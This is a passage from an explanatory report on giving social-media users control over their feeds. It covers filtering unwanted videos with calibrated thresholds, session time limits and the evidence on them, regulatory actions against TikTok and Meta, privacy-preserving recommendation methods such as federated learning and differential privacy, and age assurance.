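| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.097 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.060 | Yes |

The provider uses a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 fails even though its average loss of 0.095 is below 0.10, because the 99 cases are only a sample and Lena's next list might be worse. To allow for this, the rule counts her list as a hundredth case with the largest possible loss, which is 1. The 99 known losses can then add up to at most 9, an average of about 0.091, because adding 1 gives 10, and 10 ÷ 100 is exactly 0.10. With only nine calibration cases, the allowance for the unknown case would use up the whole 0.10, so the provider would need a threshold that let no unwanted videos through in any of the nine.

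The guarantee holds only if Lena's case and the calibration cases behave as if they were drawn at random from the same population, and if raising the threshold never increases the loss.

A simple filter can meet the target and still be useless. If the one video that Lena would flag has the highest score, any threshold that removes it also removes everything else. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and didn't flag. This is safe only if users don't flag those videos when they see them again. They occasionally do, mostly when they skipped the video the first time, so the method reuses a video only if the user watched enough of it then.

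The researchers tested the method on Kuaishou's records, using more than three million interactions between 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos. For lists of up to 20 videos, it met or beat every target with four scoring models. Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality as the targets got stricter. Replacing them preserved more of that quality, although both versions lost some videos that people would have wanted. When the researchers dropped the watch-time condition and reused any unflagged video, the method missed its targets.

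These tests replayed old data, so they don't show how people would react to seeing more repeats. Lena might prefer an occasional dieting video to the same bread tutorial every week. The method also assumes that what people consider unwanted stays the same, and it counts an unwanted video equally whether it appears at the top of the list or the bottom.

A bigger limitation is that people rarely flag anything. About 29% of the Kuaishou users gave negative feedback during the month, and 60% of those flagged fewer than one in every thousand videos they watched. The share of flagged videos is therefore usually far below 10% already, so a target of 10% would change almost nothing. A target of one in a thousand would be more meaningful, but the rule would then require at least 999 calibration cases, even if none contained an unwanted video.

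Kuaishou can easily find 999 cases by pooling its users. But this produces one threshold for everyone, and De Toni and colleagues found that people who flag a lot influence it disproportionately. People who flag little then lose more videos than their own target requires. The researchers suggest calibrating on a single user's data where there is enough. That would take 999 lists, or about 20,000 videos at 20 a list. Users in the study watched an average of 7,417 videos in the month, so a typical user would need almost three months, and someone who uses the app for ten minutes a day would need far longer.

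The promise also applies only to the average across lists, so an expected share of 10% allows a list in which half the videos are unwanted, as long as enough other lists have none. It counts only the videos people flag, so a video that Lena hates but swipes past counts as acceptable. Making the flag button easier to reach would give the provider a more accurate count, and the filter would have to remove more videos to keep the same promise.

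## Choosing how long a session lasts

Lena might like every video the app shows her and still wish she had put her phone down an hour earlier. Controls over content can't help her stop, and may even make stopping harder, because she has fewer reasons to leave a feed with fewer videos she dislikes.

Companies keep people in a feed with several features, and each needs its own control:

| Feature | How it lengthens a session | Control |
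|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | The next video starts unless the viewer stops it | A switch that makes the app wait for a tap |
| Endless scrolling | The list never ends, so nothing prompts the viewer to consider leaving | Stopping points, such as a page that ends after 20 items |
| Notifications | Alerts bring people back after they have left | A switch, or quiet hours |
| Ranking for time spent | Videos that hold people longest move up the list | Less weight on viewing time |

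Switching autoplay off may change little in feeds where people already swipe from one video to the next, and a stopping point may do more. Users rarely control how much weight the feed gives to viewing time, because the company sets it.

A user can also limit how long a session lasts. A reminder shows her how long she has been watching. A dismissible limit blocks the app until she taps a button or enters a code, and a firm limit keeps it closed until a set time, such as the next morning.

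### Planning 30 minutes and staying 90

Lena decides at nine in the evening to watch short videos for half an hour. She keeps choosing to watch one more and is still watching at half past ten, though she never decided to stay that long. Economists call this a self-control problem, meaning that people use more of something in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

In this invented example, each half hour of watching gives Lena some enjoyment that evening but makes her more tired the next day. She gives that tiredness full weight when she plans her evening, but only half as much once she is watching.

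| Half hour | Enjoyment | Cost tomorrow | Value when she plans | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 9 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 10 | −6 | −1 |

Lena plans to stop after the first half hour, which she values at 6 points, because every later half hour has a negative value. At the time, the second and third half hours seem worthwhile, so she stays for 90 minutes. By the values she used when planning, her evening is worth 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 points instead of 6.

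### A limit she can dismiss and one she can't

Suppose Lena sets a 30-minute limit. If she can dismiss it with a tap, she will, because the next half hour seems worth 2 points. A firm limit makes her stop when she planned to.

But one evening the app is live streaming her sister's wedding, and the second and third half hours each give Lena 20 points of enjoyment. Even after subtracting everything she loses the next day, the 90 minutes are worth 6 + 12 + 11 = 29 points. A firm limit would end the session after the first half hour, leaving her with only 6 points.

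The app could instead let her extend the limit after a five-minute wait. Because the extra time would start later, she might weigh the downside for the next day as she did when planning. She would decline the extra time on an ordinary evening but wait for it on the evening of the wedding. The table's values for each evening use the standard she applied when planning.

| 30-minute limit | Ordinary evening | Wedding evening | Nine ordinary evenings and the wedding |
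|---|---|---|---|
| She can dismiss it with a tap | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| She can extend it after five minutes | 6 | Just under 29 | Just under 83 |
| She can't override it | 6 | 6 | 60 |

The firm limit works better for Lena than the dismissible one unless more than about one evening in five is like the wedding. The wait works best here only because we assume that the temptation fades within five minutes. If Lena still wants the next video just as much after the wait, she will extend the limit every night.

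### Whether the later choice counts too

One objection is that Lena is still an adult making a choice when she wants to keep watching. She may know things she didn't know at nine o'clock, such as that her morning meeting is off. Her plan may have come more from guilt about screen time than from any harm it does her. The example favours the plan because it uses the values she held in advance. By the values she holds while watching, 90 minutes are worth 10.5 points and 30 minutes only 8.

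Her view the next morning can help settle this. If she regrets the extra hour and keeps the same limit, the limit reflects what she wants both before and after watching. If she is glad she stayed, she should raise it. A good limit is therefore hard to change during a session but easy to change for the next day, so that Lena can act on her later preferences without cancelling the limit just when it is meant to apply.

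A session limit that a user sets and can revise serves her own wishes even when it annoys her, but a limit that a company or government sets for her needs another justification.

### What happened when adults could set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested time limits with about 2,000 American adults, starting in April 2020. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day.

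Allcott and colleagues gave some participants, chosen at random, an optional tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override a limit immediately. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Of the people with the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

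These results partly answer the objection about the later choice. People who regretted a limit could loosen it for the next day or opt out of limits permanently, but only about 4% opted out. Most still wanted their limits after feeling the effects for weeks.

The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants money to cut their use for three weeks, equivalent to $2.50 for each hour they cut. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using these apps is partly a habit, and that cutting down now makes it easier to use them less later.

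Using a model of habits and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This exceeds the 22 minutes saved by limits because, in the model, using the apps less today also reduces demand later. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the effect varies widely between people. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A single limit for everyone would therefore be pointless for some people and too loose for others.

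The gains in well-being were modest. The payments improved participants' overall ratings by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The limits improved them by 0.04, which could have been chance. The brief also cites a 2025 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for five weeks and a similar measure improved by about 0.05. The evidence doesn't show that limits make people much happier, so the best argument for offering them is that many people want them.

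A limit hidden in a settings menu would probably do less than Phone Dashboard did, because the surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. The volunteers also weren't representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. Some people who would benefit may not think they need a limit. People in the comparison group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use.

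### Adding a wait, and removing autoplay

The researchers also used Phone Dashboard to test the wait in Lena's example. They randomly assigned people with limits to versions that let them extend their time immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Allcott and colleagues are studying these differences in separate work. In the brief, they call the right amount of friction an open question and note that most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit immediately.

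Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen put the pause before another app opens. This could help someone who opens a feed without thinking, but it doesn't help Lena, who opened the app on purpose and whose difficulty comes half an hour later.

The brief divides features such as autoplay into addictive and engaging ones. Both kinds increase the time people spend. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would choose to keep it. If a trial switched autoplay off and people watched less, that result would not show which kind autoplay is. The researchers would also have to ask people, before their next session, whether they wanted autoplay back.

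In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on which features are addictive, to inform lawsuits and policy.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok gave users under 18 a default time limit of 60 minutes, but they could continue by entering a passcode, according to the broadcaster KEYT. In October 2024, journalists reported on internal documents cited in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that in TikTok's own experiment, teenagers' average use fell only from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%.

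Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok wanted the feature to have a small effect. According to the complaint, the company had three measures of success, and reducing teenagers' screen time was not among them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) also reports an allegation that an executive approved the feature only if its effect on the company's "core metrics" was minimal.

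These are one side's claims about the company's motives, but the 1.5-minute drop comes from TikTok's own test. That test doesn't show that time limits fail for teenagers in general. The adults with Phone Dashboard volunteered for a study and chose their own limits, whereas TikTok showed its prompt to teenagers who may not have wanted it. A passcode also takes only seconds to enter. Louisville Public Media (2024) noted that TikTok publicly called this prompt a limit. Anyone comparing companies' safety features should therefore check what happens when the time runs out.

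### Two hours a day for Meta's teenage users

Meta's settlement with the American states includes a limit that teenagers can't dismiss. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), lists the main time rules for teenage users:

- They get a total of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook by default.
- They can't use the apps from midnight to 6 a.m.
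- A notice interrupts them after 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Longer and more prominent pauses follow once they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day.
- Meta blocks notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and silences them during school hours.

Meta must also show teenagers prompts with a clear option to turn autoplay off. Previously they could not turn it off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). PPC Land reports that the six-month period for the product changes began on 27 August, so Meta has until late February 2027 to make them.

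Teenagers can make the time settings stricter, but only a supervising parent can loosen them. A sixteen-year-old who wants to spend 45 minutes a day on Instagram could use the tool much like Lena's limit, provided she can't undo her own setting halfway through a session. For a classmate who wants three hours, the two-hour cap is a restriction that Meta and the states agreed on, and only his parents can lift it. The cap may be good for him, but calling it user control would be misleading.

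The case for giving parents this power is that teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. Allcott and colleagues therefore expect teenagers to show little demand for limits, and suggest that parental controls can limit their use instead. But a parent might lift the cap just to end an argument, and a teenager whose parents don't supervise the account can't get more time even for a good reason. The default at least protects teenagers whose parents never open the settings. PBS News' *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* notes that critics had faulted Meta for safety features that people had to turn on themselves.

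A two-hour cap mainly affects heavy users. If teenagers used Meta's apps as much as the Kentucky documents show they used TikTok, the average user would never reach the cap. Those who reached it could move to another app, as some adults did when Meta took away their algorithmic feeds in 2020. The settlement gives the states a reason to prevent this. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the states receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount.

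### What the European Commission wants to change

The European Commission wants both to limit session time and to change the features that lengthen sessions. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.

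The Commission also found that TikTok's time tools did not seem to work because they were "easy to dismiss" and added little friction. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, change its recommender system, and "over time" end features such as infinite scroll. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

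In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It found that people could easily dismiss Meta's time tools, even those on by default for teenagers. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less focused on engagement.

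Meta objected that the findings overlooked significant steps it had taken to protect teenagers. Country News' *EU demands Meta dismantle addictive design features* (2026) reports that the company pointed to a setting that can cap daily screen time at 15 minutes. But the Commission's complaint was that people can dismiss the cap, and even a low one is little use if they can. Less than seven weeks later, Meta agreed to the two-hour cap in the United States, so it could presumably build a firm limit for Europe too.

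Turning autoplay off by default is a fairly mild demand, because people who like it can turn it back on. The case for this default is strongest if autoplay is addictive in the sense Allcott and colleagues use. If most people would choose to keep autoplay, the default would protect a minority, and everyone else would need a few taps to turn it back on. A much stricter bill, introduced in the US Senate in 2019, would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and given everyone a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day.

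In November 2026, the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok, concerning "rabbit holes" of similar videos on subjects such as weight loss. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time for recommendations and give more weight to what users say they prefer. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

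This change would affect how long people stay as well as what they see. The Kuaishou data support it to some extent, because watch time did not reveal which videos people would flag. But the company would know much less about people who never press a button or write an instruction, and their recommendations could get worse even though they hadn't refused anything. Reducing the weight on viewing time, or ignoring it only for people who ask, would be less risky.

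### When a time limit makes the service worse

A person who sets a time limit is refusing more of the feed, but not necessarily the rest of the app. If Lena's 30 minutes run out and she can't read a message from her sister, she has lost a function that has nothing to do with why she set the limit. The company could prevent this by closing the feed and leaving the messages open.

Meta's two-hour cap partly meets this test. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the cap disables everything except direct messages and settings. A teenager who has reached it can still ask a friend for a lift home, but can't check her football club's page to see where tomorrow's match is.

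Meta could reply that every exception weakens the limit, because a teenager who can open one page can keep opening others. This is a serious problem for a firm cap, but the app could allow a narrower exception, showing only pages the user has searched for by name, without recommendations or a next video. An adult's voluntary limit can be looser, because if Lena wants to get around hers by looking up videos one at a time, she could also just raise her limit for tomorrow.

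The app should also let users choose what the timer counts. If it counts every minute in the app, Lena uses up her whole allowance for videos by messaging her sister for an hour. She might want that if her aim is to look at her phone less, but not if she only wants to stop scrolling.

A badly timed notice can also spoil something the user chose deliberately. A notice that interrupts endless scrolling after 15 minutes may be welcome, but the same notice could cover the screen in the middle of a recorded lecture. The app can usually wait until the video ends. A live stream may not end for hours, so a small message at the edge of the screen would be better.

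Switching autoplay off should stop the app from adding videos that Lena didn't ask for, but if it also stopped a playlist she had made herself, she would have a reason to turn autoplay back on. A ten-second wait between pages could help someone who asked for it, but it would be a detriment if the company imposed it only on people who had refused profiling, much like the breaks in Meta's less personalised advertising option.

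A time limit needs very little data. The app has to count minutes but not record which videos the user watched, and the phone can do the counting without sending anything to the company. Someone who refuses profiling should therefore get the same time controls as everyone else. If a user lost her 30-minute limit when she turned personalisation off, missing data would not be a valid reason.

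## Getting recommendations without being monitored

A phone can count the minutes Lena spends watching without sharing what she watched. Choosing her next video is harder, but several methods can do it with less monitoring than most feeds use now. If a company could use one of them at reasonable cost and doesn't, it can't call the resulting drop in quality unavoidable.

The table lists six methods, roughly from the least personal data used to the most.

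| Method | What the ranking uses | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Popular or editors' lists | Other people's views, or editors' judgment | Requests for the videos Lena plays |
| Declared interests | Topics she has picked | Her topics and her requests |
| Current session only | What she has done since opening the app | Everything she does in that session |
| Profile on the phone | Her history, stored on the phone | Her phone's requests |
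| Federated learning | Her history and patterns learned from many phones | Her phone's requests and its adjustments to a shared model |
| Central data with differential privacy | Everyone's history, with random noise added to what the company learns from it | Her full history |

Requests appear throughout because an ordinary streaming service can't send a video without learning which one the phone asked for. The service can delete the record afterwards. The phone can also download twenty videos in advance, so that the service doesn't know which three Lena watched.

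### Lists, declared interests and single sessions

An editors' list needs no viewing data, and a popularity list needs only viewing totals. Both give Lena the same recommendations as her neighbour, but a single fact she provides can improve hers considerably.

After the reset, when the company had only averages to use, the prank clip ranked first with 0.90, and the bread tutorial and the low-calorie loaf ranked last with 0.50 and 0.45. Suppose Lena now picks "baking" from a list of topics, and the company adds 0.50 to every baking video. The tutorial rises to 1.00 and the loaf to 0.95, which puts them first and second. The software only looks up videos that match a topic she named, so this can probably still count as a non-profiling feed, much like a feed of accounts she follows. But people can't name every interest they have, and "baking" also brings in the cake decorating that Lena finds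 dull.

Session-based recommendation picks up interests she hasn't named. The app starts each visit with no data about her. After she watches the bread tutorial, the app checks what else people watched in other sessions that included that tutorial. Suppose that of 1,000 such sessions, 300 also included the prank clip and 120 included a video about sourdough starters. The prank clip appears in 30% of all sessions anyway, so bread viewers are no more likely than anyone else to watch it. The sourdough video appears in 1% of all sessions, so bread viewers are twelve times as likely to watch it, and the app shows her that one next.

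The first screen of every visit still has to come from a general list. The company also sees the whole session, and Lena has to trust it to delete the record when she leaves. If the company can link the session to her, predicting her next choice from her last ten minutes is probably still profiling under the GDPR. A platform therefore couldn't safely offer this method as its only alternative under Article 38 of the DSA.

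### Keeping the profile on the phone

With an on-device profile, the company sends the phone a batch of candidate videos with their descriptions and average ratings. The phone scores them against a history stored only on the phone, shows Lena the highest-scoring ones, and adds her reactions to that history. Some apps already do the final reordering of videos on the phone.

Choosing the batch is difficult. A phone can't examine billions of videos, so the company has to pick candidates without knowing what Lena likes. Suppose it sends 2,000 videos at random, and one video in 2,000 is about repairing antique clocks. Her neighbour, whose hobby is repairing them, would get one clock video on average, however much data his phone holds about his tastes. If his phone requests clock videos, the company learns about his hobby. The phone could instead request "crafts and repairs". If one video in 50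 in that category is about clocks, the batch will contain about 40, and the company will learn only something vague about him.

An on-device profile satisfies someone who refuses profiling because she doesn't want a company to keep a file on her, but not someone who dislikes software predicting her reactions, since the phone makes the same kind of prediction that the company's servers used to make. A platform should therefore offer an on-device profile alongside a non-profiling feed, not in place of it.

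### Learning from many phones

Lena's phone can't discover from her history alone that people who bake bread also tend to enjoy choral music. That takes data from many people, and federated learning is a way to find such patterns without collecting their histories:

1. The company sends every phone the same model, which is a long list of numbers that turn a viewing history into scores.
2. Each phone adjusts the numbers to fit its own user's history better.
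3. The phone sends back the adjustments and keeps the history.
4. A server averages the adjustments from many phones and sends out the improved model.

Suppose the number linking bread to choirs starts at 0.10. Three phones calculate changes of +0.06, 0 and −0.03. The average is +0.01, so the number becomes 0.11 for everyone.

But an adjustment can reveal its sender's interests. If only one phone raises the number for antique clocks, a server operator who can read each phone's adjustments separately will guess why. Encryption can restrict the operator to reading the total, and each phone can add random noise to its adjustments before sending them.

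### Hiding one person's data in noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Take two sets of data that are identical except that one includes Lena's record. A method is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

P(result in S with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without her record)

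and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, her data can't affect the result at all. At ε = 1.1, no result is more than about three times as likely with her data as without it.

One of the simplest ways to achieve this is randomised response, which comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 users watched a video about gambling debts. Each phone answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. If 2,000 people watched the video, the company can expect:

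- 2,000 × 3/4 = 1,500 people who watched it and say yes
- 8,000 × 1/4 = 2,000 people who didn't watch it and say yes

That makes about 3,500. If nobody had watched, about 2,500 would have said yes anyway, and each real viewer adds half a yes on average. So the company subtracts 2,500 and divides by one half:

(3,500 − 2,500) ÷ 1/2 = 2,000

The standard error, the typical size of the error from chance, is 2 × √(10,000 × 3/4 × 1/4), or about 87, so the company learns the total fairly well. Yet only 1,500 of the 3,500 people who say yes, or 43%, watched the video, so any of them can plausibly deny having watched it. The company still learns something about each of them, because a yes raises the chance that the person watched from 20% to 43%. A yes is three times as likely from a viewer as from anyone else, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

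The noise obscures unusual tastes the most. If only 20 of the 10,000 users watch videos about antique clocks, an error of 87 hides them completely. With ten million users and the same proportions, 20,000 people would watch clock videos and the error would be about 2,700, so the company could detect them. This kind of privacy therefore reduces the accuracy of recommendations more on a small service than on a large one.

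Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If Lena's phone answered the same question every day with fresh randomness, a month of answers would contain about 22 yeses if she had watched the video and about 8 if she hadn't. To prevent this, the phone can save its first answer and repeat it.

A company can get much more accurate totals by collecting the true answers and adding noise only to the published count. For the same ε, the typical error is then a little over 1 instead of 87, so companies have a good reason to prefer this central version. But the company then has everyone's full history, so it can still monitor Lena, and the noise protects her only from outsiders who see the results.

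A service can add noise centrally without ruining its recommendations. In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, McSherry and Mironov (2009) adapted several leading algorithms from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, without greatly reducing their accuracy. They added noise while learning how films relate to one another, then combined the result with each person's own ratings to make recommendations. The second step could run on the person's phone. It needs her real tastes, because a recommendation that barely depended on her data wouldn't be very personal. However, predicting ratings in an old data set is a much easier test than running a live video feed.

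### A live trial with 22 people

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) combined several of these methods in a working film recommender. They tested it on a catalogue of 8,807 titles with 22 participants in six countries, but don't say how they recruited them. They say the test lasted 53 days, although the dates they give, 25 January to 21 March 2026, span 56.

Each participant's device trained a model on its own viewing history. It capped the size of its updates so that no one person could change the shared model much, added noise at ε = 2.0, and sent the updates encrypted. This is weaker protection than in the gambling example. A phone using randomised response at ε = 2.0 would report the true answer 88% of the time. Slokom and Bellogin don't specify whether ε = 2.0 covers a single update or the whole trial, which makes a large difference if the devices sent many updates.

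Participants could switch between standard recommendations and a diversity mode, in which 60% of the list came from a wider range of genres and 40% was personalised. They could also block titles, see why a title appeared, or choose a local-only mode that stopped their device from contributing to the shared model.

Participants clicked on 65.37% of the standard recommendations and 62.07% of those in the diversity mode. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation when they have an explicit choice. The evidence is weak. The trial produced 1,867 recommendations, and if half came from each mode, chance would often create a gap of about 2 points between two equally good modes. Participants also chose when to switch, so they may have used the diversity mode when they wanted to browse or couldn't find anything they liked.

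The participants made 248 changes to their settings, about 11 each, and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 on average. People rarely use such controls on commercial apps, but these participants were volunteers testing a system built around its controls. Their clicks were also unusual compared with those on Alibaba's personalised home page, where customers clicked on 4.5% of the products.

The trial shows that a federated recommender can run for weeks with real people and give them lists they use. We can't tell from it how much quality they lost, because no participant had an ordinary centralised recommender or a non-personalised list for comparison. This kind of research is still new. *FedFlex* (2025), which describes an earlier live study of diverse federated recommendations, found no previous live user study on fairness or diversity in such systems.

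Even this trial involved some monitoring. The viewing histories stayed on people's devices, but Slokom and Bellogin logged interactions and settings changes to measure the results, and kept encrypted interaction data on servers. A commercial service that wanted to prove its private feed was good would face the same problem. It could count clicks with randomised response, but it would need many more than 22 people.

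### How much history a feed needs

A company that collects data centrally can still collect less of it. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. For a feed, one practical question is how many views the company needs to record before extra ones stop improving the recommendations.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega and colleagues removed parts of users' data and measured how well standard algorithms still performed. The average loss could be small, but some users lost much more than others. So it matters whether a company has to maintain quality on average or for each person. If 100 recorded views are enough for Lena but her neighbour's interest in clocks only becomes clear after 1,000, a limit of 100 looks harmless on average but gives him a poor feed.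 A company could let him choose to keep a longer history without keeping one for everybody.

Newer controls often limit how a company uses data without limiting what it collects. The mock-up by Wu and colleagues has separate sliders for demographics, searches, interactions, declared interests and social connections, and an icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most to its recommendation. This would help Lena notice that her age was driving her recommendations and turn its influence down, but the company could still store it.

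Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would use information from other businesses, such as purchases on their websites, to choose posts and shape its AI's responses as well as to target advertisements. Someone who buys a tent online might see more Reels about camping. Users can refuse this use, but Meta is withdrawing a separate setting that let them disconnect such activity from their accounts. The changes were due to start in July 2026 in the United States and some other countries.

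Meta is right that it isn't collecting anything new. But a person who disconnected her shopping data from her account chose something stronger than a promise not to use it for personalisation. The difference matters to someone worried about leaks or future uses, though Meta describes the two settings as covering "similar ground".

### What people reveal by refusing

Even if a method keeps Lena's history perfectly private, the company still has other people's histories. If her sister and her closest friends all watch baking videos, the company can guess that she would too. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) estimates how well someone could in principle predict what Twitter users write. The posts of a person's contacts alone provided about 95% of the achievable accuracy. This is a theoretical ceiling for predicting words,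 and a real system guessing at tastes in video would do worse, but it suggests that a company could still predict some of a person's tastes without that person's history.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it is designed only to hide whether Lena's record is in the data. If a private calculation finds that people who follow a certain baker enjoy choral music, the company can apply that finding to Lena even if she never contributed any data. Only a rule about use, such as the rule against profiling in a non-profiling feed, can stop this.

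AI assistants give platforms another source of data about people. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user, including messages the user sent them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions for Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, show it mapping users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. The people on these maps had no chance to refuse, though this isn't evidence that Meta uses the maps to choose posts.

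Opting out also reveals something about a user. Suppose 1% of an app's 10,000 users are journalists, and 12% of the journalists turn profiling off, compared with 4% of all users. Of the 400 people who opt out, 12 are journalists, or 3%. Knowing only that someone opted out, the company can triple its estimate of the chance that she is a journalist. In Slokom and Bellogin's trial, participants who opted out also saw a screen that collected their reasons. Those reasons are useful to researchers, but a company that collected them would learn still more about its most private users.

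A company should treat the profiling setting only as an instruction and not use it as data for any model. Making profiling opt-in also helps, because if everyone starts with it off, leaving it off reveals very little about a user.

The app can respect a lasting choice only if that choice is stored somewhere. If the company stores it in Lena's account, it applies on all her devices, but she has to sign in. If her browser stores it in a cookie, she can stay anonymous, but clearing her cookies also erases her opt-out. Either way, she gives up little privacy if the record is a single "off", which reveals far less than a log of what she watches.

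Content preferences can reveal sensitive information. If a recovering gambler filters out betting videos, the company can infer from his settings that he probably has a gambling problem. His phone could instead store the filter and remove betting videos from each batch of candidate videos the company sends. To use the filter on his laptop too, he could copy it there in encrypted form, with a key that only his own devices have.

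### When protecting teenagers means checking everyone

Meta must work out which users are teenagers to apply the two-hour cap and the other default settings for teenagers in its settlement with the American states, which means assessing adults as well. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, welcomed the tools for families but warned in Fortune (2026) that the settlement will "subject all users to invasive age assurance".

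ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains how the agreement limits the data this produces. Meta may keep the data it gathers for an age check only for the minimum period it needs to determine someone's age status. It then has to queue the data for deletion immediately and delete them within a reasonable period. There are two main exceptions:

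- Meta may keep data about children under 13 as far as it needs them to develop and test a model that detects such children.
- It may keep a record of which checking method a person went through, to detect cheating. It must delete this record within 90 days once that purpose ends.

Meta must keep both kinds of data in the least detailed form that works, and may not use them for anything else unless the law requires it. These are good rules, and stricter than a general promise to collect only what is necessary. But they don't apply to the birth date a user enters or to the result of the check. Meta needs the result to keep applying the cap, so it keeps the label "teen" or "adult" after deleting the evidence behind it. The clause also doesn't stop Meta from using that label in other ways, although other laws might.

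Personal data can still be exposed before they are deleted. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside vendor may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The vendor had been using the photos to review appeals about age.

Those appeals arise because age estimates are imprecise. A company can't know from an estimate of 15 to 19 whether someone is 18, so it may ask for an identity document. Aliya Bhatia, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, has written that systems estimating age from faces are more likely to misjudge people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. If the system mistakes a 30-year-old for a teenager, she may have to choose between showing her passport and accepting limits meant for children.

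Mistaking teenagers for adults leaves them unprotected. Within a year, the age-checking methods that Meta buys from other companies must misclassify no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 as adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Even if Meta complied fully, up to one in ten users aged 16 or 17 could therefore miss the protections. A stricter limit would protect more teenagers, but would probably require more evidence from everyone near the age boundary.

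A company can offer some protections without knowing anyone's age by giving them to everybody. If every account started with a chronological feed and autoplay off, adults who wanted something else could change the settings. But if only adults may lift a limit, such as the two-hour cap, the company has to find out which users are adults. Defaults that users can change therefore intrude on privacy much less than restrictions do, which is a reason to use a restriction only where a default wouldn't be enough.

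### Conversations with an AI assistant

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, videos and advertisements they see on its apps in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of a person who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots. Meta regards the chat as the same kind of signal as liking a page about hiking.

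Fortune (2025) reported that users could keep their conversations with Meta AI from influencing advertisements only by not using the assistant at all. Meta doesn't appear to have added an opt-out as of early December 2026. According to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*, Meta's policy excluded users in the UK, the European Union and South Korea when it began. It is unclear whether Meta has since extended it to them.

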